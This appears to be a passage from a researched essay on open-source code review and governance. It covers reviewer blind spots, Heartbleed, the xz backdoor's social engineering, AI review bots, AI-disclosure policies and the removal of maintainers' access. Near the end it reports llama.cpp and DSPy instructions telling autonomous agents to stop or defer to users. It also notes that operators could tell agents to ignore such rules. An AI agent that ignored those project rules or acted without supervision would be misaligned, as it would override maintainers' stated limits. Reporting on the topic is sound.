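Medical researchers call this a case-control study. It starts from people who have a disease and people who don't, and looks for differences in their past. Because Paul and colleagues collected the two groups separately, 516 out of 890 is not the rate at which reviewers catch flaws. Comparing the kinds of flaw is more useful.

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
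|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Reading or writing outside a block of memory | 42 | 16 |
| Weak access control | 8 | 58 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Using a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

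Reviewers were good at catching flaws visible in a few lines of code, but bad at catching those that required running the program or knowing how distant parts of it behaved. The search method may exaggerate this difference, because it found only comments containing at least one of the 105 words, and some kinds of problem have more recognisable names than others. The list of missed flaws is also incomplete, since it includes only those that somebody eventually found.

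The last row bears on the Minnesota trial because Wu and Lu's paper was about the same kind of flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Chromium OS reviewers hardly ever caught these flaws, yet Linux reviewers rejected all three flawed patches. The Linux reviewers may have been better or luckier, or they may have had other reasons to reject the patches.

Paul and colleagues then built a statistical model to see which features of a review were associated with catching a flaw. Given one review that caught a flaw and one that missed a flaw, the model would pick out the catch about 91% of the time. The number of directories a change touched mattered most, with reviewers more likely to miss the flaw when the change touched more of them. Reviewers did better when they had often reviewed the same file before and when the review took longer. The odds of a catch were about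 four and a half times as high when the change was a bug fix. This is another reason not to read much into the Minnesota result, since those patches all posed as bug fixes.

Paul and colleagues found that reviewers who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss a flaw. They suggest that the cause may be fatigue or haste, or that spotting security problems is a separate skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. They also found that the number of reviewers made no significant difference. Similarly, *SeRe* (2026), which presents a collection of security-related review comments, cites an analysis of 3,126 open-source projects in which more thorough review went with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers had little effect. After a bad flaw, a steward may therefore gain less by requiring another approval than by requiring smaller changes and reviewers who know the file.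 These are correlations, however, and projects may assign extra reviewers to changes that are already risky.

Reviewers also spend little of their effort on security. *SeRe* cites a finding that only 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned security, and *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites a share under 1% among 430,000 comments from open-source projects. A low share is partly expected, since most changes have no security flaw to discuss. But *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an older study of two projects in which three quarters of the changes that reviewers prompted concerned maintainability, and only a quarter concerned what the code did.

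### Heartbleed

Code review failed to catch the missing length check that caused Heartbleed. Robin Seggelmann wrote the feature, and Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, reviewed and merged it. Seggelmann later told the press that the reviewer had not noticed the missing check either, The Register (2014) reported. The Register suspected that nobody else had studied the code before other software makers adopted it.

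Neither man intended any harm. The program used a number in a message from another computer without checking it. When an author forgets such a check, the reviewer sees no suspicious line and has to think of the one that ought to be there. In the Chromium OS study's categories, Heartbleed could count as unchecked input, which reviewers nearly always missed, or as reading outside a block of memory, which they usually caught. Whichever category it belongs in, it was probably hard to catch because the check was missing.

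People outside the project eventually found Heartbleed by testing the finished software. For the kinds of flaw that reviewers miss, Paul and colleagues recommend fuzz testing, which feeds a program masses of malformed input to see whether it breaks, and automated tools that scan the code. OpenSSL's present rules, which require two approvals and a test for each new function, would have provided one more chance to catch Heartbleed, but someone would still have had to think of testing a message that misstated its length.

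### The xz backdoor

Seggelmann and Henson were honest, as were most of the people whose mistakes Paul and colleagues counted. The xz case of 2024 involved a dishonest contributor who had become the reviewer.

Nearly every Linux system includes XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing data. Lasse Collin had maintained it for more than a decade, largely alone and unpaid. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches, which Collin merged.

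In the spring of 2022, people whom nobody on the project's mailing list seemed to know began to complain that patches waited too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin answered in June that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take on a larger role. One of the complainers then urged him to hand the project over. Nobody has proved who these people were, but many who have studied the messages suspect they were working with Jia Tan, because their names appear almost nowhere else.

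By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes without asking anyone, and from March 2023 also published releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let anyone with the right key take control of many machines through their remote login service. Development versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions included them. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, publicly reported the backdoor. He found it while investigating why logins on a test machine were using so much processor time. Distributors withdrew the releases within days, before the backdoor had reached most users. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

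Collin made no obvious mistake as a reviewer. For more than a year, the patches he reviewed were mostly good, and Tan and colleagues found that projects tend to reward a record of accepted changes with commit rights. A patient attacker can build that record with good patches. The complaints about delay then made promoting the contributor look like the responsible choice, and for a neglected project it often is.

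In code review, someone other than the author judges whether a change is good. Once Jia Tan had maintainer's rights on xz, Jia Tan could make changes without anyone else's approval. A rule requiring a second person's approval would have left the reviewing to Collin, who had accepted help because he had too little time. OpenSSL requires two approvals, so a lone attacker would have to find an accomplice or deceive two colleagues. Changes to Linux pass through more people, but each of them accepts much of the work from those below on trust.

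Three years earlier, readers of Edge's article on the Minnesota affair had argued about whether the kernel should require real names. Several thought a long-standing pseudonym with a good reputation was worth at least as much as a legal name, since its owner would not want to lose that reputation. This assumes the owner plans to keep using the name. Jia Tan spent more than two years building a reputation and was evidently willing to throw it away.

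The Minnesota affair had made some maintainers suspicious of strangers. Guenter Roeck, a kernel developer whom Edge quotes, wrote that he was now much less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he didn't know. That attitude would have stopped an outsider like George Acosta but done little to stop a contributor the maintainer had known for two years.

### AI reviewers in 2026

In 2026 the Linux kernel project began using a review bot called Sashiko, which can check every patch (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). In August the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski announced funding to run Meta's AI models on patches. The developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out problems that one model reports falsely.

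False alarms take up a maintainer's time, as the Minnesota patches did. *SeRe* cites an experiment that combined several conventional code-scanning tools. Together they found more vulnerabilities, but 76% of their warnings were irrelevant. Comparing several models should reduce such warnings. It helps less with flaws that all the models overlook, and models trained on much the same code may well overlook the same flaws.

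*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) separately measures whether an AI reviewer blocks a dangerous change and whether it identifies the actual vulnerability. The gap between the two was largest for flaws that consist of something missing. Out of 14 such cases, CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, and PRGuard, a research system running on a DeepSeek model, each blocked nine. PRGuard identified the vulnerability in all nine, but CodeRabbit did so in only three.

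Blocking a patch without identifying its flaw still keeps the flaw out for a while. But the author learns nothing useful from the block, and may fix whatever the reviewer did complain about and resubmit the patch with the flaw still in it. A maintainer who looks into the complaint and finds it baseless may merge the change. Anyone who scored only the blocks would rate the two systems equal. The refusals of the Minnesota patches are ambiguous in the same way, if reviewers did refuse them for the wrong reasons.

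AI reviewers, like human ones, also seem to struggle when a vulnerability depends on code outside the change. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* reports that, in a further set of seven cases, an agent identified three of the four vulnerabilities at the easier levels. It identified none of the three whose evidence lay outside the changed files, although it blocked each of those at least once. The sample is small, but the results fit the pattern in Chromium OS, where reviewers struggled whenever they needed to know how code elsewhere behaved. The approach does work on real software, in which the same project found twelve vulnerabilities and demonstrated each with a working proof.

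AI reviewers did much worse in older tests. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) ran GitHub's AI reviewer on code with known vulnerabilities and found it ineffective for many of them. The reviewer's comments were rare, varied between runs and were mostly unrelated to the flaws. That result is more than a year old, and the models have improved a lot since, so it is a poor guide to what a bot can find in December 2026. A test on known flaws may also overstate the ability of newer models, which could have seen the same flaws in training.

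None of these tests settles who is responsible when the bot is wrong. A Reviewed-by line in Linux carries a person's name, and if that person later proves careless, other developers can trust them less. Developers can trust a bot less too, but that doesn't penalize the bot. In practice the responsibility stays with the maintainer who applies the patch, even if several models approved it and the maintainer, with fifty more waiting, looked at it for a minute. Meta, which is paying for at least some of the models, does not sign off on the patches.

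AI review might help most in projects like xz, where it could give a lone maintainer a second check that doesn't depend on how long a contributor has been around. But whoever runs the repository decides whether to act on the bot's objections. Jia Tan could have overruled the bot or switched it off unless someone else had to approve.

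## Rules on AI-written code and how far contributors follow them

Human and AI reviewers can examine a patch, but they cannot see how its author made it. A programmer who spent a weekend on a bug and someone who pasted the bug report into a chatbot may submit identical code, so a rule that treats them differently depends on what they choose to disclose. Hundreds of projects have adopted such rules for contributions made with AI since 2025. These rules are the best current test of whether stewards can enforce a norm about how people work.

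Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, mention two practical reasons for maintainers to ask about AI use. Reviewers may want to read more carefully when the sender does not fully understand the code, and a large language model (LLM) sometimes repeats its training data almost word for word, which could bring someone else's copyrighted code into the project. Maintainers also complain of "AI slop", meaning patches and bug reports that look plausible but turn out to be worthless.

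### Linux and the Assisted-by tag

In July 2025, kernel developers began discussing a tag that would record the use of AI tools in a patch's description, near the author's sign-off. Kees Cook opposed banning the tools because he thought a ban would be unrealistic and impossible to enforce. Others disagreed about where to disclose AI use. In the mailing-list thread *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), Konstantin Ryabitsev argued for the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, where an author can explain in a sentence or two what the model did and how much of it they rewrote. Unlike a tag, which stays in the kernel's permanent history, a cover letter usually survives only in the mailing-list archives.

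At their annual summit in Tokyo late that year, the maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin promised to put this in writing but did not commit to enforcing it. Torvalds expected little from a document. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) recounts his argument from that January that the people who send slop do not label it.

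The kernel documentation released with Linux 7.0 barred AI agents from adding sign-offs, since only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, and made the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. Contributors who had used AI were to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version, so that the project could track how AI's role was changing. A separate patch, *[PATCH] docs*, added a warning that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

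By July 2026 some maintainers wanted to reduce or remove the tagging requirement. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising and gave the project little information. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, accepted the change and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags entirely. Jeff Layton proposed a patch to delete the requirement, arguing that the data was flawed and nobody had explained what it was for.

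Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that he already found the tag useful for many patches in his subsystems. If he suspected that someone had left it out, he could ask them, and if they lied, "that's on them". Two other developers used the information to decide how to review a patch, though one said a plain sentence at submission would do as well. Another asked how much help should count, since the document did not distinguish a patch that an LLM had written in one go from one that the author had then checked carefully. In the discussion of Brauner's change, a developer doubted that anyone could enforce a more detailed rule across the whole kernel, or would want to.

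About thirty maintainers met again in Prague on 8 October 2026. By then, LWN had counted 18,533 changes, excluding merges, in the 7.3 development cycle up to its seventh test release, and 1,884 of them (about 10%) had the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because one counts patches and the other counts people, who may not use an LLM for every patch. But the gap is too wide for the tag to have been a usable record of LLM use. A month before the meeting, Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026) suggested in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tag could settle the matter, but the record was too incomplete for that.

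Linux Stans reports the reasons for noncompliance that came up in Prague. Some contributors had never read the rule. Others knew it but didn't disclose their LLM use, partly because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the requirement or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed of using the tools, and he worried that a mandatory tag might scare them off. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but most others at the meeting did not. The maintainers agreed to drop it and ask for the information in the cover letter instead, as Ryabitsev had suggested more than a year before.

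The kernel's sign-off rule also relies on the author's word, yet it has lasted for decades. One difference is that a missing sign-off always breaks the rule, and a script can detect it. A missing Assisted-by line may mean that the author broke the rule or that they used no AI, and nobody can tell which from the patch. In Prague, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann replied that it would help him decide whom to spend time teaching. If the kernel required one of the two tags on every patch, omitting both would visibly break the rule, and contributors who wanted to hide their use of AI would have to state falsely that they had used none.

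Levin posted a patch the next day to remove the requirement from the documentation and the related check from the kernel's checkpatch script. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal, but Laurent Pinchart argued that the project should still set clear expectations, even if some contributors would ignore them. Torvalds answered that by the same logic developers should give up compilers and write in assembly language to prove that they understood their code. He expected them to understand what they submitted, whatever tools they had used. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), several prominent maintainers backed Levin's patch, but nobody had merged it as of 16 October.

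Torvalds's reply is a good argument against a ban, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure, which does not stop anyone from using a tool. Pinchart's point also has some merit in general, since many honest people follow a rule simply because it exists. But this rule had been in the documentation for most of a year, and most AI-assisted patches had probably gone in without the tag.

LPAR's hostile blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) makes two other objections. Without the tag, nobody will be able to tell later whether AI-written code increased defects. And because purely AI-generated material gets no copyright protection in the United States, the kernel might be harder to protect under its licence if nobody can identify its AI-written parts. Both concerns are real, but a tag on a tenth of the changes would not have resolved them either. Comparing tagged with untagged patches would have meant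 comparing people who disclose AI use with everybody else.

The week after the summit, Torvalds posted ten patches that Anthropic's Claude Code had written under his direction to fix an old performance problem. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays a report that reviewers then found a race condition, an error in the timing of parallel tasks. Everyone knew how Torvalds had made those patches, but a maintainer reading a stranger's patch usually does not know how it was made and cannot assume that the stranger understands it as well as Torvalds understood his.

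### What 281 policies require

Many other projects have kept the kind of rule that Linux is giving up. Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub for rules on AI, looking in dedicated files, contribution guides and instruction files for coding agents. They found policies in 245 projects, about 12%, and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including Linux. The three researchers classified the 281 policies by hand. Two of them classified a sample of 30 separately and agreed 90% of the time.

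Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Fifteen, including those of the Zig programming language and the video downloader yt-dlp, forbid AI for any kind of contribution. The permissive policies usually set conditions. Across all 281, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and 43.4% hold the human contributor responsible for the code. Contributors must disclose AI use under 48.8% of the policies, 4.6% explicitly make disclosure optional, and the rest do not mention it.

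Maintainers seem to object more to AI-written conversation than to AI-written code. Twice as many policies forbid AI in comments, discussions and reviews (27.8%) as permit it (13.9%). Maintainers of the database DuckDB may hide any comment they believe an AI wrote.

Projects differ on how contributors should disclose AI use. Most of those that specify a place want the disclosure in the pull request description, and others want it in the commit message. RustPython requires an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model, and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that many coding agents add automatically. The maintainers of the Python library Requests make contributors remove any such line. A contributor to several projects can easily break one project's rule by following another's. Many policies apply only to "significant" or "substantial" AI use. The game engine Godot is unusual in defining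 the word, and presumes that changes of fewer than 15 lines are trivial.

PicoClaw, an AI assistant, has the rule closest to Gleixner's joke. Every pull request must state whether the code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. Kornia, a computer-vision library, has a similar scale, and its maintainers promise not to punish anyone over the unclear boundary between AI-assisted and AI-generated work. That promise matters because fear of a backlash was one reason kernel developers kept quiet.

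Hora and colleagues also recorded what maintainers threaten to do about slop. They found 188 such measures:

| Countermeasure | Times found |
|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 |
| Ban or block the user | 39 |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 |
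| Label the pull request | 4 |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 |

Closing pull requests makes up 48% of the measures and banning users 21%, but only about a third of the policies include a threat to close pull requests, and about a seventh include a threat to ban users. The study did not measure how often maintainers carry out these threats.

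Most of the threatened penalties are for poor work rather than a failure to disclose, so a maintainer can apply them without knowing whether AI wrote anything. The rqlite project, for example, may close any pull request that "appears to be" slop. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, does not penalize AI use but rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use. That rule is easier to apply than one requiring proof, but it will sometimes lead maintainers to reject code written by hand.

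Most of the policies are very new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated policy files from a set of 10,000 projects, and 84 of the files dated from 2026. Maintainers had already revised about half. Among the few revisions with a clear explanation, the most common purpose was to tighten quality control, and the next was to clarify disclosure rules.

### How many contributors disclose

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, counted disclosures in quantum-computing projects and in other scientific software written in Python. Between January and September 2026, the median quantum project had disclosures in 0.43% of its pull requests, compared with 4.56% for the median project in the other group.

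Part of the difference may come from whether projects ask for disclosure. All eight non-quantum projects requested it in the form contributors fill in to open a pull request, compared with three of the eleven quantum projects. But the groups differ in many other ways, and projects varied more within each group than between the groups. In some projects one person made most of the disclosed commits, up to 97%, so a project's rate can depend largely on one conscientious developer.

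These percentages are lower bounds on AI use, because they count only what contributors disclosed. The commit counts also miss some disclosures, since they include standard attribution lines but not statements in ordinary prose. The compliance rate would be the share of AI-assisted pull requests whose senders disclosed the AI use, and it can't be calculated without knowing how many pull requests were AI-assisted. If AI helped with half the pull requests in a project at the 4.56% median, about one in eleven of those senders complied. If it helped with 5%, about nine in ten did. The 5% figure is hard to believe, given that 715 of 917 respondents to a survey by Li and colleagues used AI for quantum tasks, but that survey counted people and can't show what share of pull requests involved AI.

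Contributors disclosed AI use in 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop. This figure comes closer to measuring compliance, because most of those pull requests probably did involve AI, but the sample includes only work that maintainers considered bad. People who use AI carefully and disclose it are less likely to be flagged, which would make 14% too low for AI users in general. The figure could instead be too high if disclosure makes maintainers quicker to call something slop. Some of the flagged work may also have been written by hand, and not every project requires disclosure.

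The figures are even less informative about outright bans. Where a project forbids AI, the number of disclosures will be close to zero whether contributors obey the ban or hide their AI use. A ban also gives them more reason to hide it, since anyone who admits to using AI loses the contribution. Kernel developers left out the tag when they risked only disapproval, so people who break a ban are probably no more forthcoming. But a ban may persuade many people not to use AI, or not to contribute, and pull requests don't record those decisions. To measure this effect, researchers would need a reliable way to recognise AI-written code, or an experiment in which they knew who had used AI.

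A ban on AI-written code can be useful to a steward even if many people evade it, because it lets a maintainer close an obviously machine-made pull request without arguing about its merits. But a rule against slop would serve the same purpose, and neither rule will stop a careful contributor who conceals their use of AI.

### Judging the sender instead of the code

If reviewers cannot tell how a patch was produced and lack the time to read everything that AI makes it easy to send, they can still look at who sent it, since an account's history is visible before anyone reads the code. Ghostty screens contributors this way by requiring a maintainer to vouch for newcomers. According to Hora and colleagues, its maintainers also keep a public denouncement list of people who have sent in clear slop. Being listed blocks a person's future contributions to Ghostty, and other projects may use the list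 too.

Other projects limit the demands on reviewers' time. Kilo Code, a coding tool, limits each contributor to three open pull requests. Docusaurus, Meta's tool for building documentation websites, requires people to discuss significant changes with the team before submitting them. Mypy, which checks Python code for errors, closes new contributors' pull requests if they are mostly the work of an LLM, though an established contributor could submit the same code and get a review. The database project PocketBase has temporarily limited pull requests to its existing collaborators. Everyone else can open an issue to report a problem or make a request, and link to a fix in their own copy of the code.

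PocketBase's arrangement resembles those of Ladybird and Codex, but the maintainers still have to read the reports, and AI can write those too. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. Li and colleagues report that it ended the payments in January 2026, after the share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%. Its maintainer blamed both AI-generated reports and poorer human ones. Ending the payments removed a reason to send bad reports, and nobody had to determine whether AI had written them.

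Rules about who submits code are easy to check, but they don't directly address whether the code is safe or written without AI. Vouching shows only that a maintainer knows someone, and the attacker behind the xz backdoor could easily have been vouched for after a year of good patches. Limits per account do little against someone with several accounts. A shared denouncement list spreads mistakes as well as warnings, so other projects could shut out a wrongly listed person before reading any of their code.

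Restrictions on outside code burden newcomers most. If a project accepts no outside code, they can't build the record of accepted changes that usually leads to commit rights. If it requires someone to vouch for them first, they have to get noticed some other way. Taking part in issues and discussions may be enough, but it is weaker evidence that someone can write good code.

The kernel may be heading the same way. LPAR quotes LWN's account of the Prague summit, in which Torvalds argued that it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute code, and to stop the teaching that developers like Kroah-Hartman had done for years. Corbet asked whether expensive AI tools might cut off bright new developers. Torvalds answered that the project wanted only serious developers, and that being serious included having the resources to take part. The loss of newcomers is hard to measure, because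 people who give up before their first patch do not appear in any project's records.

Reviewers' time is limited, however. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes one developer who gave up the work because of the time wasted on AI slop. Li and colleagues add that unverified AI contributions at community events have already shifted maintainers' time from mentoring to reviewing. So staying open to newcomers does not guarantee that they get taught. Some projects in Hora and colleagues' data have tried forbidding AI only on issues that are marked as easy and come with instructions. Beginners usually learn on these issues, and the rule presumably reserves them for people who want to learn. Like any ban on AI, it depends on contributors' honesty, but a beginner who wants to learn has more reason to follow it than someone who wants the change merged.

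### When the contributor is an agent

Coding agents can now find a project, write a change and open a pull request without human supervision. Many maintainers who welcome AI as a tool don't allow this, and disallowing autonomous agents was the third most common measure in Hora and colleagues' count. The Requests project, for example, bans accounts for bot-like behaviour such as automated mass pull requests, "whether they belong to a human or not", so its maintainers don't have to prove whether a person or a bot runs an account.

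Banning an agent is a weak sanction. A human contributor who loses access may lose a reputation, friends and work they care about. An agent has no salary or standing in the project, and its operator can often run it again from another account. The operator's loss depends on how much they value the banned account. Somebody who has used theirs for ten years loses far more than somebody who created one for the agent. The operator may not even know that the agent contributed to the project or that a maintainer banned it.

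Projects therefore try to find a person who will answer for the code. The kernel does this by allowing only humans to sign off, and 43.4% of policies do it by making the human contributor accountable. Vitest, a testing tool, labels pull requests that seem fully automated "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. This test takes maintainers little effort, because they need to know only whether someone will answer for the code, not how it was written. An agent could write a convincing reply, so the test works best on operators who are not paying attention.

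Other projects address instructions directly to AI agents. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, instruct any fully autonomous agent that reads their contribution guide to stop and to update its memory or configuration to exclude the project from its targets. DSPy, a toolkit for building programs on top of language models, tells agents to refer the matter back to their users.

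Putting rules in a project's instruction file for coding agents may improve compliance. Some kernel developers broke the disclosure rule because they had never read it, whereas many coding agents load the instruction file before they start. But this won't help if an operator tells the agent to ignore the rules or if the agent never opens the file.

Software could disclose AI use more reliably than people have. The shap project, a tool for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, gives Claude a file of instructions for tracking its own contributions, sorted by whether it worked alone, followed a user's direction or only advised. Many agents add a co-author line by default, which researchers can count. A user can delete the line, but someone who simply forgets about disclosure will leave it in. RustPython and Requests forbid the line, so they give up a form of disclosure that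 doesn't depend on the contributor remembering the rule, though RustPython asks for its own line instead.

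## Removing a contributor's access

A long-time contributor can lose a title, the right to merge changes and sometimes an income, which is far more than a coding agent's operator can lose. Taking these away, called revocation, is the harshest sanction most stewards have. They can use it fairly easily against an outsider or a lone maintainer, but have more trouble with leaders, large funders and anyone who is the only person who understands the code.

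### What a steward can take away

A long-standing maintainer holds several kinds of access, and different people control them.

| Access | Who can withdraw it | How quickly | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed role, such as an entry in Linux's MAINTAINERS file | Anyone who can merge a change to the list | On merging the change | The person's code and knowledge |
| Commit rights | An administrator of the repository | Seconds | Merged changes and the person's own copy |
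| Account on a hosting site | The hosting company | Seconds, once it decides | Any other accounts |
| Signing key | Nobody, but others can stop accepting it | When each of them updates their list | Everything signed earlier |
| Package-publishing rights | The package's other owners, or the administrators of the site that distributes it | Seconds | Versions people have already installed |
| Mailing lists and chat | Whoever runs the server | Seconds | Archives and other addresses |
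| Shared passwords | Anyone able to change them | When somebody remembers to | Every copy of a password that nobody changed |

A signing key is a secret code that a developer uses to prove that a release or a batch of changes came from them. The developer keeps the key, so a steward cannot delete it. Debian, for example, can only remove a key from its list of keys whose packages it accepts.

Most of these steps take seconds, but the steward may not be able to perform them. Ruby Central is the non-profit that runs RubyGems.org, where programmers download packages for the Ruby language. In 2025 its open-source director, Marty Haught, wanted to end two people's access to the software behind the site. According to Ruby Central's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026), he had no administrator's rights on GitHub and had to ask one of the maintainers to do it.

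Revoking access also leaves the person's work in place. Removing Jia Tan from xz did not undo two years of merged changes, and the code of several Russian maintainers stayed in the Linux kernel after the project removed them from its maintainers list in 2024 because of sanctions.

Contributors who lose access can also lose public credit for their work. Removing someone from a package's list of owners on RubyGems.org also takes that package's downloads off their profile page. Ruby Central says people in open source regard access as earned, which makes projects slow to withdraw it. The founders of GitHub are still listed as owners of resque, a Ruby package they have not updated for a very long time. When Ruby Central cleared out its GitHub teams in September 2025, it removed 15 developers. Fourteen of them had contributed nothing there since 2022 or earlier, including two who had never contributed.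 OpenSSL checks activity every quarter, which prevents unused accounts from building up like this. Because the check applies to everyone, losing access this way is less of an insult.

### How often projects exclude people

The available figures come from code-of-conduct committees, which handle insults and harassment rather than unsafe code. A steward who wanted to exclude someone for breaking a safety norm would need much the same process, with people to receive complaints, decide on them and carry out the decisions.

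The Linux kernel adopted its code of conduct in September 2018, and its Code of Conduct Committee publishes counts of the reports it receives, including in *Code of Conduct Committee report for April 2025* (Shuah, 2025) and *Code of Conduct Committee report for October 2025* (Shuah, 2026). The counts total 52 reports by the end of March 2026. Four of these led to restrictions on two people, both restricted in the year to March 2025. One could not have changes merged for a full release cycle, and the other lost access to the kernel's mailing lists for three months.

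Many of the complaints were about things the code of conduct allows. All ten reports between October 2022 and September 2023 concerned the ordinary review or rejection of patches, and the committee responded by explaining that maintainers have the right to reject code.

Fedora, a Linux distribution, excludes people about as rarely. It counted 106 reports from 2020 to 2025, which led to 23 warnings, 13 lesser moderation measures, four suspensions and two bans. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, received reports of 17 possible incidents between October 2025 and June 2026 and could not act on several of them. Small projects also exclude people. The *Transparency reports* of postmarketOS, a Linux system for phones, record a temporary ban and an account that the conduct team blocked while it asked the owner for an explanation.

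Exclusion may be rare because a warning is usually enough or because committees are reluctant to go further, and the counts don't show which explanation is right. The counts also omit people who left without complaining and exclusions that a maintainer imposed alone, such as Kroah-Hartman's ban on the University of Minnesota.

### Linux and bcachefs

Kent Overstreet, the developer who lost a release cycle, wrote bcachefs, a file system (the part of an operating system that organises stored data) that had been in the kernel since January 2024. Slashdot's *Flamewar Leads to Declining of Bcachefs Pull Requests During Linux 6.13* quotes a message he sent to another developer during an argument about how the file system requests memory. He wrote "Get your head examined" and added an obscene instruction to leave.

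Overstreet had broken the code of conduct's rule against personal attacks. Under the Linux kernel's guide to interpreting the code, the committee first tries to settle the matter with the person, then asks for a public apology in the place where the offence happened. If that fails, it can recommend that the Technical Advisory Board, which also investigated the Minnesota patches, ban the person for up to one development cycle. Two-thirds of the Board must approve, and committee members who also sit on the Board do not vote. The Board appoints the committee and is itself elected, as the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o reminded Overstreet during the case.

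The committee had updated this procedure shortly before using it on Overstreet. Phoronix's *Linux CoC Announces Decision Following Recent Bcachefs Drama* reproduces the November 2024 ruling, in which the committee found that he had taken "insufficient action" to repair the damage. The Board approved refusing all his pull requests for the 6.13 cycle, about two months. It's FOSS reported that Torvalds had already turned one down because of the open case. Overstreet complained in a blog post.

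He had little chance of an appeal. The guide used to let the Board overturn a committee decision by a two-thirds vote. In March 2025, *[PATCH v2] Documentation/CoC* replaced that power with advance approval by the Board, and the guide describes no other way to appeal.

The sanction took effect because all changes to the official kernel pass through Torvalds, and he complied. According to the guide, a ban depends on the cooperation of maintainers and server administrators. The sanction also affected people other than Overstreet, since bcachefs users had to wait for his fixes or get them outside the official kernel.

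The ban ended on schedule, and by the summer of 2025 Overstreet and Torvalds were in conflict again. Linux Journal's *Bcachefs Ousted from Mainline Kernel* traces the break to journal_rewind, a new recovery feature that Overstreet submitted when kernel custom allowed only fixes. Torvalds complained that Overstreet was still developing the file system during the weeks meant for stabilising a release. Overstreet argued in a comment on LWN that the restriction on late features had "never been a hard rule", that other developers broke it all the time, and that a file system's first priority was to avoid losing users' data.

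Ts'o gave a different reason that August. He told Overstreet that many kernel developers wanted bcachefs out "Not because of the code, but because your behavior." Both reasons may have counted. Torvalds did not have to choose between them, because the decision was his alone and no committee voted on it.

*Bcachefs goes to "externally maintained"* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Torvalds changed bcachefs to that status in the MAINTAINERS file at the end of August. He later deleted the code from Linux 6.18. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 6.18 to Ship Without Bcachefs* quotes him as saying he did so because the copy in the kernel had gone stale. Overstreet now distributes bcachefs as a separate module that users add to their kernels.

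When a subsystem has several capable developers, a steward can remove one and promote another. Nobody took over bcachefs from Overstreet, so the kernel lost both the file system and its developer. The kernel could do without bcachefs because Linux has other file systems and few people depended on it.

### Rust's moderators and the core team

The Linux committee judged someone with less power than Torvalds, who enforced its decision. Rust's moderators came into conflict with the project's leaders.

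Rust's core team led the project, and its moderation team upheld the code of conduct. On 22 November 2021 all the moderators resigned at once. Slashdot's *Rust's Moderation Team Resigns to Protest 'Unaccountable' Core Team* quotes a letter in which moderator Andrew Gallant wrote that the core team had made itself "unaccountable to anyone but themselves" and that the moderators therefore could not enforce the code. The moderators kept the case behind the dispute private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the core team had done anything wrong. But the moderators had no procedure for sanctioning the core team and nobody above it to appeal to.

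The moderators achieved more by resigning than they had through their formal powers. Three days later, the project's leaders promised next steps and thanked the interim moderators in *In response to the moderation team resignation* (Rust Project, 2021). In *Follow-up on the moderation issue*, Levick and Bos (2021) apologised to all members for taking so long to say more. By the following April, the core team, the moderators, the team leads and the project's representatives at the Rust Foundation shared a chat channel, according to *Governance Update* (Rust Project, 2022). The new moderators closed the original case in May 2022. In *Concluding the events of last November*, one of them, Sybiern (2022), attributed part of the delay to the lack of well-defined procedures.

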